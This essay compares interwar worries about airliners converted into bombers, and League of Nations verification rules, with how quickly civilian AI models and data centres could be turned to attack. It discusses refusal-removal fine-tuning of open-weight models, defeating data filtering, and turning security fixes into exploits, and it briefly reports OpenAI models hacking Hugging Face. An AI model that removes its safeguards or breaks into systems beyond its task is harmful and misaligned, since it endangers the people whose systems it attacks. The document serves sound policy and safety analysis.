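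Even so, Germany needed a long time to turn its aviation into an air force. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Britain's official history of its home defences, gives figures for the end of 1934, almost two years after Hitler took power. On paper, Germany had formed 22 of the 48 squadrons planned for the first stage. They held 146 aircraft, 100 fewer than they should have. The German air ministry owned 565 aircraft of suitable types, but many lacked engines or other essential parts. Germany was therefore short of equipment as well as organisation, even though it had excellent factories and a government that wanted an air force quickly.

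### Four German aircraft

German firms later produced several aircraft that appeared as both airliners and bombers. The table gives rounded figures for early versions.

| Aircraft | First flight | Civil version | Bomber in service | Top speed as a bomber (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G 24 / K 30 | 1924 | Airliner for nine passengers | Mid-1920s, with foreign air forces | Under 200 |
| Junkers Ju 52/3m | 1932 | Airliner for up to 17 passengers | 1934 | 275 |
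| Dornier Do 17 | November 1934 | Fast mail and passenger aircraft that the national airline, Lufthansa, declined | Early 1937 | 355 |
| Heinkel He 111 | February 1935 | Airliner for ten passengers | Winter of 1936–37 | 370 |

Junkers developed the G 24 airliner and the K 30 bomber side by side. The bomber had added bomb racks and gun positions, but the wings, engines and most of the fuselage were the same. Junkers had therefore done the difficult part of the conversion during design, before anyone ordered a bomber. Its Swedish factory supplied more than twenty K 30s to the Soviet Union.

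The Ju 52 is the best test of conversion. In the summer of 1936, Germany sent twenty to General Franco in Morocco, and they first carried his troops to mainland Spain. Mechanics then fitted two for bombing, and in mid-August those two hit the Republican battleship *Jaime I* at Málaga, about two weeks after the first aircraft had arrived. Ju 52s went on to bomb Madrid. They did well until November, when the Republic received Soviet fighters, including the I-16, which could reach about 450 kilometres an hour. The Germans then had to use the Ju 52s mostly at night, and in 1937 they began to replace them with Heinkels and Dorniers.

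However, the air force had not taken these aircraft from an airline. Junkers had been building a bomber version as a stopgap since 1934, with fittings for bombs and guns. Holman makes the same point in History News Network about the Ju 52s that Germany used in Spain and Poland. The two weeks in Spain therefore show how quickly an air force could convert a transport that its makers had prepared for the change.

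The attack on Warsaw on 25 September 1939 needed still less preparation. About thirty Ju 52 transports flew over the city while men shovelled some 72 tonnes of incendiaries out of the side doors. By then Poland's fighters were gone and the defenders had few guns left. The attack confirmed the Air Commission's 1932 warning that any aircraft could endanger civilians "without alterations of any kind".

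The Heinkel He 111 and the Dornier Do 17 were bombers from the start. The first He 111 prototype was the bomber version. Heinkel showed the aircraft to the public in January 1936 as a fast airliner, with a smoking compartment for four passengers in the space meant for bombs, but Lufthansa flew only a handful of the civil version. Later historians mostly think the Do 17's origin as a mail plane was a cover story, although older books say that Lufthansa rejected the mail plane and the air ministry rescued it. At the end of 1933, the ministry had ordered a "freight aircraft with special equipment", which meant a bomber.

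Both designs took about two years to go from first flight to bomber squadrons, about as long as an ordinary military aircraft. The civil label gave Germany a respectable reason to develop bombers in public but did little to shorten the work.

Britain had a similar experience. Lord Rothermere, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, ordered a fast private transport from the Bristol company, and it first flew in April 1935. It was faster than the RAF's newest fighter, so the Air Ministry asked for a bomber based on it, the Blenheim. Bristol had to raise the wing to make room for bombs underneath, and squadrons did not receive the Blenheim until March 1937.

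### Second-rate bombers

Holman thinks the fear of converted airliners was somewhat exaggerated, and that the main reason was probably capitalism. Airlines have to make a profit, so they want aircraft that are cheap to fly, whereas air forces will pay heavily for the speed to reach a target and escape. By the late 1930s most airliners were too slow to keep up with military aircraft and would have been "target practice for fighter pilots". *Steam-Driven 'Planes*, published in the Auckland Star in March 1921, had already reported a prediction that civil and military types would diverge as aircraft became more useful commercially.

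In a comment on Holman's essay, Andrew D. Todd argued that bombers and airliners of the 1930s had much in common. Designers improved both with smaller wings, longer runways and higher flight, he wrote, and could swap engines between them almost as easily as tyres. He thought the two diverged clearly only in the 1960s. Holman conceded the similarities but said that civil aircraft had a poor record as bombers and that air forces consistently preferred specialised designs. He concluded that 1930s airliners would have made second-rate bombers.

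The Royal Air Force's own choices support him. Sykes, Chief of the Air Staff at the end of the war, proposed that the peacetime RAF should include commercial bombers, which Holman remarks was ill-advised for Sykes's career. The RAF went on to buy specialised bombers. But in Airminded's *Notes towards a history of the commercial bomber in New Zealand* (2013), Holman suggests that small air forces valued convertible airliners because they could not afford long-range bombers or patrol aircraft, and he found evidence for this in New Zealand's archives.

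The clearest case of a true conversion is that of Germany's civil Zeppelins, which the country took over in August 1914, gave a basic refit and used to raid Antwerp in September. According to Airminded, they may have been the only commercial bombers that ever saw action. The conversion took about a month, but Germany already had military airships, crews and bombs.

A second-rate bomber could still be dangerous in a short war. Holman explains that people who believed in the knock-out blow expected the first days to decide the war, so they cared most about how many aircraft each side could send at once. If they were right, a country could have lost half its converted airliners in a week and still won.

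### Article 28 of the 1930 draft

The Preparatory Commission tried to stop governments from preparing to convert civil aircraft for military use. Under Article 28 of its draft convention, in the League of Nations text of December 1930, governments promised not to prescribe military features in the construction of civil aircraft, so that builders could aim purely at safety and economy. The article also banned peacetime preparations for installing weapons in civil aircraft in order to convert them.

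Under the rest of the article, governments would not require airlines to employ staff with special military training. They could lend military personnel or aircraft to airlines only temporarily, and any they lent would count against the country's military limits. They would not subsidise air routes that existed mainly for military purposes, and they would encourage airlines in different countries to make economic agreements with one another.

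Article 28 addressed the right problem, because the aircraft easiest to convert, such as the G 24, were those whose makers had planned for conversion. A ban on such preparation could have added weeks or months to the conversion time without making airliners intended only for civilian use any worse.

But the rules had large gaps. The ban on preparation covered work done "in civil aircraft", so a government could have stored bomb racks in a warehouse next to the aerodrome without clearly breaking it. An airline could hire former military pilots as long as nobody required it to. Many military features also had civilian uses. A strong floor and a wide door help with freight, and extra fuel tanks help on long routes.

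The commission's draft allowed merchant ships some preparation for war but allowed civil aircraft none. Article 19 was similar to the rule for aircraft, except that it let owners strengthen ships' decks to take guns of up to 155 millimetres. Article 35 required governments to report these ships, so everyone would know about them. Navies had long armed merchant ships in wartime and wanted to keep doing so.

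The conference tried to go further in 1932. *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (De Madariaga, 1932) records that a sub-committee had drawn up rules on civil aircraft, their personnel, subsidies and publicity, but had not yet dealt with supervision or with an international regime for some of the aircraft. Without supervision, Article 28 would have relied on each government to report its own violations.

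### Conversion time, detection and response

A limit on bombers protects a country only if the other side's conversion takes longer than it takes to notice and do something about it:

conversion time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the start of the conversion until another government is sure of it. Response time runs from then until the threatened country is safe, either because the attacker has backed down or because allies or defences are in place.

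Interwar events give a rough idea of response times. In October 1925, when Greek troops entered Bulgaria, the League's Council got them to withdraw within about a week. After Japan attacked Manchuria in September 1931, the League took 17 months to condemn it, and Japan kept the territory. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the British army of the early 1930s could mobilise one infantry division and one cavalry brigade in just under three weeks, compared with six divisions in 1914. Britain's July 1934 plan to enlarge the RAF would have taken until the end of 1938 or early 1939.

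The table compares three cases, assuming that foreign governments needed 14 days to detect a conversion. In the first, a country has racks, bombs and crews ready and converts its airliners in 7 days. In the second, the conversion takes 30 days, about as long as it took to convert the Zeppelins in 1914. In the third, the country spends two years building a proper bomber force.

| Response | Response time | In time against 7 days? | In time against 30 days? | In time against two years? |
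|---|---|---|---|---|
| League Council, at its pace of 1925 | 7 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain mobilises one division | 21 days | No | No | Yes |
| League, at its pace of 1931–33 | 17 months | No | No | Yes |
| Britain enlarges its air force | More than four years | No | No | No |

No response works in the 7-day case, because detection alone takes twice as long as the conversion. Faster diplomacy would not have helped without quicker detection or a rule, such as Article 28, that slowed conversion. In the 30-day case, the League would have succeeded only if it had performed as well as it did in its best cases, which involved small countries.

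The Air Commission had the same worry. Its report warned that an aggressor who attacked suddenly in peacetime might get military or psychological results before the victim could organise its defences or the League could step in, and that peace would then be hard to restore. The argument assumed that bombing would work about as quickly as believers in the knock-out blow expected.

The victim can also use any time an attack needs to succeed, so that time belongs on the left side of the condition with the conversion time. If conversion took 7 days, as before, and the victim could hold out for 60, it would have 67 days in all, enough for the League of 1925 (21 days including detection) or for the British division (35 days). In 1940 and 1941 London held out against specialised bombers for much longer than 60 days. Large countries therefore had more time than their governments believed. Hungary,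 with its exposed capital and no air defences, may have had as little time as it feared.

Fighters already on duty could respond to a raid even if nobody had noticed the conversion, but in 1932 they were not very reliable. The speed of bombers had doubled since 1918, so British fighters had to take off while the raiders were still out at sea, and the huge concrete mirrors meant to pick up the sound of engines gave disappointing results. Groves argued in a 1934 book, discussed in the New Zealand newspaper article *Do Aircraft Menace Civilisation!*, that defenders in the First World War had often failed to find the raiders. A slow airliner had a reasonable chance of getting through at night, though radar later reduced that chance considerably.

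### Fewer bombers, more important airliners

Disarmament made conversion more important, as the French had argued. Suppose a converted airliner is worth a quarter of a real bomber, and one country has 200 airliners and its neighbour 50. If each also has 500 bombers, they have the equivalent of 550 and 512.5 bombers, so the first country is only 7 per cent stronger. With 50 bombers each, the figures are 100 and 62.5, and the first country is 60 per cent stronger. With no bombers, they are 50 and 12.5, and the first country is four times as strong.

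The first country's total strength has fallen by more than 90 per cent, so the most damage either country could suffer is far less than before. But the weaker country may feel less safe, because it has also lost the bombers it could have used to retaliate. It would have to ask for help or build new bombers, which takes years.

The argument that airliners could become bombers was convenient for air forces. *Disarmament and Rearmament* reports that governments rejected abolishing military aircraft because nobody could abolish civil aircraft or control them effectively. It also notes that the British Air Ministry was reluctant to give up a weapon its staff had great faith in. Even officials who knew that airliners made poor bombers had a reason to stress the danger, because doing so helped them keep their military bombers.

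Abolishing all military aircraft, as Baldwin would have liked, would also have removed the fighters. Holman's description of airliners as target practice holds only if there are fighters to shoot at them, and the Ju 52s over Spain did well until Soviet fighters appeared. Without fighters, a second-rate bomber would have been good enough. A treaty that abolished bombers and kept fighters would have been much safer, but its inspectors would have had to distinguish fighters like the Hawker Demon from bombers like the Hawker Hart, the aircraft the Demon was based on.

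## How quickly a civilian model or data centre can be turned to attack

In the 1930s, a government needed racks, bombs and trained crews before its airliners could attack a city. Using a civilian AI model for an attack may take only a different request. A limit on military AI, like a limit on bombers, works only if conversion takes longer than detecting it and responding. An attacker could use an existing model unchanged, train an open-weight model further, or take over the chips in a data centre that normally serves customers.

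### Finding flaws to repair or to exploit

A model used to secure software may need little conversion to attack it. Defenders and attackers both search for a flaw and check that it really lets an outsider in. Their work differs only after that, when the defender writes a patch (a correction to the code) and the attacker breaks in.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at this work, although it had not been built specially for security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described it as a general-purpose model similar to an earlier Claude. He supported the decision and expected models with such abilities to spread before long.

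Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious.

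One flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that would have let an attacker put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers patched it. An attacker with the same model would not have needed to convert anything, because the exploit that proved the flaw was real was already a working attack.

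Repairs took much longer. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The total was low partly because many reports were recent, and it may have missed patches that maintainers didn't announce. But a patch protects people only once they install it, which adds to the delay.

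Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start until someone released an equivalent. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six or seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. It puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. By these estimates, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026.

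Other companies expected the head start to be short. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

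A company that keeps its model on its own computers can also watch for misuse and close an account within minutes, but only once it has noticed the misuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner. OpenAI was far better placed to notice than a foreign government would have been, because the models were its own.

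### Attacks made from published repairs

Defenders can also speed up an attack by accident. Open-source developers usually publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see roughly where the flaw was. Skilled people have long found flaws this way, but it took time.

Researchers at Epoch AI tested how well GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, could turn security fixes into attacks. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim had only to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal saved passwords (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

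The gap can be even shorter outside the laboratory. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how its author fixed a flaw in a web library he helps maintain. Minutes after he published the proposed fix, his server logs showed strangers probing for that flaw. He found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the problem, so keeping the fix private for longer might not have helped much. This is one maintainer's experience, and the logs do not prove that the strangers used AI. But if an attack can follow a fix within minutes, the old practice of fixing a flaw first and warning users later no longer gives them much time.

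### The cryptography findings of 2026

Some weaknesses are in the mathematics that keeps data private, and replacing that mathematics takes much longer than patching a program. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using the AI model Mythos Preview had improved the known attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither result affected a system in use.

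Anthropic published details of both attacks but was much more cautious with another set of findings. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography (methods based on regular grids of points). They also do not affect the new American standards for withstanding quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

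The conversion time here is the time another laboratory would need to make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI made it independently, so a third company probably could. The response is to move to the new standards, and both companies support the US government's call to do so faster. They had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but are aiming for the first half of 2027 instead. A rival six months behind them might find the weaknesses at about the time they finish. It could be earlier, because the companies have not revealed when they made the discoveries. Most hospitals and government offices will take longer to move, since they have less money and learned of the problem later.

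### Altering an open-weight model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can retrain it to comply. How much danger this adds depends on what the model can then do and whether further training can also make it more capable.

Before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight model in years, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods. Their training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as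 capable as possible in biology and hacking.

| Area | Effect of the extra training | Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Below it on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
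| Hacking | Slight gains, within the margin of error | No better on any test | Could not complete any attack on a simulated network without hints |

The hacking scores barely changed because the original model had not been refusing those tasks. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches, and training on 264 hacking puzzles did not fix this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model stayed below its "High" level of risk in both hacking and biology. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

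OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model. However, few attackers could match its training methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training dataset was small and that their hacking exercises included no undiscovered flaws in real software.

The study's larger problem is its age. In August 2025 a costly attempt to make an open-weight model good at hacking achieved almost nothing, but by October 2026 a newer one could attack Firefox for $1,000. Wallace and his co-authors had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

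A developer can try to make a model harder to alter by never teaching it the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents that might teach facts related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

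The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within several hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They also still lacked this knowledge after training on harmless text, which quickly undid one of the best earlier protections.

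This is a real improvement, but the simulated attacks were small. Each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour. A million dollars, the minimum budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, would buy 500,000 chip-hours at that price, almost 15,000 times as many. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack, but not how long it would take a government to overcome the filtering.

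Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it answered well. Adding a second kind of protection helped, but no combination they tried withstood both further training and supplied information. Their tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. Filtering is also poorly suited to software security, because most of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and a model without that knowledge would be useless to the software firms that pay for it.

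A government can ground a fleet of airliners with one order, and a foreign inspector can count them on the airfield. Model weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, which is why AISI calls the open release of a dangerous model a persistent and irreversible risk. A government can only act before the release or protect the likely targets afterwards.

### Redirecting a data centre

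A government could also take chips that normally serve customers and use them to train a new model for attack. According to Epoch AI, one of the largest data centres, which Anthropic uses at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about as much computing power as 700,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. If each of the 700,000 H100s performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in a well-run training job, the site would need:

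(5 × 10^26) ÷ (700,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days

A data centre built to serve customers might train a model much more slowly. Training one large model requires all the chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a model answering questions can run on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with other groups. If poor connections cut the useful speed to a quarter, the same run would take 83 days. Manufacturers have also begun to sell chips designed only for running models, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts more such specialisation. The operators would also need training data, tested software and engineers who had managed a large run before, all of which an AI company has but an ordinary cloud provider may not.

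Running many AI agents would be quicker. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents already produce most of the traffic on commercial AI systems. The operator therefore already has the necessary software running on suitable chips, and only has to give the agents different instructions.

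*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, just over four times as long as an employee, so this means about 33 million to 167 million agents at once. With a cheaper model, the figure is about 1.9 billion.

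China has received about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A country with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate could run 3 million to 17 million of the most capable agents. If it redirected 1 per cent of them, it would have at least 33,000 agents looking for flaws day and night, and its commercial customers might not notice the loss.

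Estimates of how much work AI agents could do on existing hardware are very uncertain. In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a plausible range of 400,000 to around 300 million. These estimates also don't measure whether the agents are good enough for the task. If one agent cannot break into a network, ten thousand like it may not be able to either.

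Memory limits the number of agents more than computing power does. A chip running an agent has to keep a record of the agent's long session in fast memory, and Li and Bye based their estimate on how much of that memory manufacturers can supply. For the same reason, Li (2026) rates chips by their memory and connections as well as their operations per second in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that froze computing power would not have frozen the number of agents, because each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as the year before.

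Capacity for long agent sessions may also become scarce, according to Epoch AI. If it does, a government that took over a large share of it would push out paying customers, and their complaints and rising prices would give other countries some warning. Without that warning, outsiders would depend on inspection or spies, because satellites can show a data centre under construction but not what its chips are computing.

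### Comparing the times

The table gives rough estimates for each kind of conversion. The conversion times follow from the figures above, but the detection times are mostly guesses, since governments have little experience of detecting such conversions.

| Conversion | Conversion time | Detection time | Response time | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses a closed model | Minutes to days | Minutes to weeks, by the developer | Minutes, to close the account | Sometimes |
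| A government uses a model it controls to find software flaws | Hours to days | Probably not until an attack | Two weeks or more for each patch | No |
| An attacker works backwards from a published fix | Minutes to days | None, if developers assume it will happen | Days to weeks, until users have the update | Rarely |
| An attacker removes an open-weight model's refusals | Hours to days | Probably not until an attack | Weeks or more, to protect targets | No |
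| An attacker spends $1 million on further training | About three weeks on 1,000 chips | Probably not until an attack | Weeks or more, to protect targets | No |
| A data centre switches to hostile agents | Minutes to hours | Days if many customers lose service, otherwise perhaps never | Weeks or more, to protect targets | No |
| A data centre starts a very large training run | Three weeks to three months, plus preparation | Days to weeks if many customers lose service | Weeks to months | Sometimes |

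A developer that catches a customer misusing its model can respond quickly because the model runs on the developer's own machines. This helps against criminals, but it does not help enforce a treaty between governments, because the government that controls the developer may be the one preparing the attack.

A large training run, like building a proper bomber force, takes long enough for others to react if they notice it. But a country would need such a run only if its existing models were not good enough. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for war, yet it could already find thousands of software flaws.

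### What still takes time

As with bombing, the time an attack takes helps the victim, and biological attacks take the longest. A model can explain a laboratory technique in seconds, but someone still has to obtain the organism and equipment, grow the material, keep it alive and spread it. Each step can fail, and some require purchases that a supplier might report. Airlines in the 1930s similarly had aircraft but lacked bombs. Wallace and his co-authors found that their altered model was weakest at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment, which is where a novice would most need help. Models have improved quickly since then, so control over materials is probably a more lasting obstacle than lack of expertise.

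Cyberattacks need no factory, but an attacker can exploit a flaw only on reachable systems that run the affected software. The Firefox attacks worked only on people who visited the attacker's page before receiving the update. Repeated attempts may also expose an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably alert its owner.

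Hickey counts connecting a model to military hardware, testing it in military conditions and making it compatible with existing systems as part of the work of conversion. This work delays armed forces, and the longer it takes, the easier it is for other countries to tell military use from civilian. Integrating a model with a missile or a command centre could take years, whereas a program that finds software flaws needs almost no integration.

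Polls in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a poll of individuals could miss an attack on a power company, and the second poll came before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. That month the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had been relaxed about the cyber risks of open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He noted that emergency security teams were under strain, but took this as a sign that the defence was working.

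Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of knowing their own systems. They can also repair a flaw permanently, which forces an attacker to find another. During the first three weeks of a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, users patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source repairs largely because companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Many of Anthropic's partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches.

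Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's models in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thought this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its defences in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. How much defenders benefit therefore depends on who they are. Mozilla has engineers who can repair hundreds of flaws in one release, but a hospital may have to wait for a supplier's patch and then for a time when it can safely switch off the equipment.

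## Inspection, and what it gives away

If a government can adapt civilian technology for attack within days or hours, its rivals have to watch that technology in peacetime. Inspection is one way to do this, but an inspector who looks closely enough to catch a violation may also learn how another country's weapons work or how its companies make their products. Governments refuse inspection to protect these secrets as well as to hide cheating, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies.

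### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Vaynman and Volpe use this trade-off to explain why some technologies are harder to control by treaty than others. In their theory, distinguishability determines how closely inspectors have to look. It depends on whether military and civilian versions differ in appearance, manufacture or deployment, and on how long conversion takes. A warship has armour and heavy guns, so a spy with a view of the shipyard may be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and outsiders cannot tell which it is doing without going inside.

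Integration determines what else the inspectors learn, and it is high when a technology is cheap and has many uses in the armed forces and the economy. If a treaty banned armed drones, inspectors checking a civilian drone factory might also learn how the company builds its power systems and how many military drones the country could make in a war. An inspection of a nuclear plant reveals less, because the plant is separate from most other military and industrial work.

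The two properties give four combinations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Technology creates few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspection is risky, but governments need little of it (warships) |
| **Low distinguishability** | Governments need close inspection and can tolerate it (nuclear plants) | Governments need close inspection and cannot tolerate it (cyber weapons) |

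Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Of the 29 cases, five fall in the dead zone, and only one produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

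The most persuasive cases are technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

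Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting weapon. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

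Politics also changed in these years, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge. The Soviet Union had caught up in missiles by the 1970s, which made limits more attractive to both sides. The ratings of the technologies are also Vaynman and Volpe's own. Some of their cases are weak evidence. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty limits them, but it is hard to think of a government that wanted one.

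### How the theory rates aircraft and computers

In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable and highly integrated throughout 1903–2020. They argue that combat aircraft had no civilian counterpart and that interwar designers had different aims, since airlines wanted range, payload, comfort and economy while air forces wanted speed and manoeuvrability. They also rate airships as highly distinguishable, because a military airship needed a new gondola with bomb bays and gun mountings.

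The rating suits fighters much better than bombers. In the League of Nations' *Report of the Air Commission to the General Commission* (1932), the Air Commission worried specifically about range and payload. The rating for airships is also questionable, since Germany needed only about a month in 1914 to turn civil Zeppelins into bombers. The appendix tests the rating for aircraft against the Treaty of Versailles and several agreements since 1953, but leaves out the failure at Geneva. A separate rating for large aircraft in 1932 would probably have been lower, which would make that failure easier to explain.

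The appendix's rough rating puts semiconductors in the dead zone, along with high-performance computers. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall there too. They argue that only the inner workings of an AI system would reveal a military purpose, and that governments will not show those to a rival.

Engineers can change how distinguishable a technology is, as they did with missiles. An inspector would need to examine less if a chip could run models but not train them, or if it kept a trustworthy record of its work. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which also made verification easier. But chipmakers have no comparable reason to make their products easier to inspect, so governments would have to ask or pay them to do it.

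### The returns proposed in 1930

The Preparatory Commission wanted governments to report on themselves. Under Article 36 of the League of Nations draft convention, each would send the League the highest number and total horsepower of its military aircraft during the year. Under Article 37, each would also report the number and total horsepower of its registered civil aircraft, and what its national and local authorities had spent on civil flying. The League would publish the figures.

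These totals would have concealed the aircraft that mattered most. A country with 100 airliners of 900 horsepower and 1,000 light aircraft of 100 horsepower would have reported 1,100 aircraft and 190,000 horsepower. A country with no airliners and 1,100 sporting aeroplanes of about 173 horsepower each would have reported the same totals. The draft was much stricter about warships. Article 34 required governments to report the dimensions and largest gun calibre of almost every new warship within a month of starting work on it.

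Even an honest government might have struggled to fill in the form. When the Air Commission asked about civil aviation in March 1932, the American delegation reported 10,673 civil aeroplanes. The federal government had licensed only 7,547, and the delegation could not say accurately how owners used the rest. No agency collected figures on what states and cities spent on aviation. American officials did not ask about military features in civil aircraft, which Article 28 would have stopped governments from prescribing. South Africa, whose Minister of Defence was in charge of civil aviation, had no statistics on passengers or distances flown. Both replies are in the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932).

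A Permanent Disarmament Commission would have studied the returns and reported every year. Governments would have appointed its members, who were supposed to act independently. The commission could use information from any "responsible source", and each member could call witnesses. If one country accused another, the commission would hear both and publish a report, without counting the votes of members those countries had appointed. But it had no right to visit an aerodrome or a factory, so only spies, journalists or a government's own citizens could have exposed false figures.

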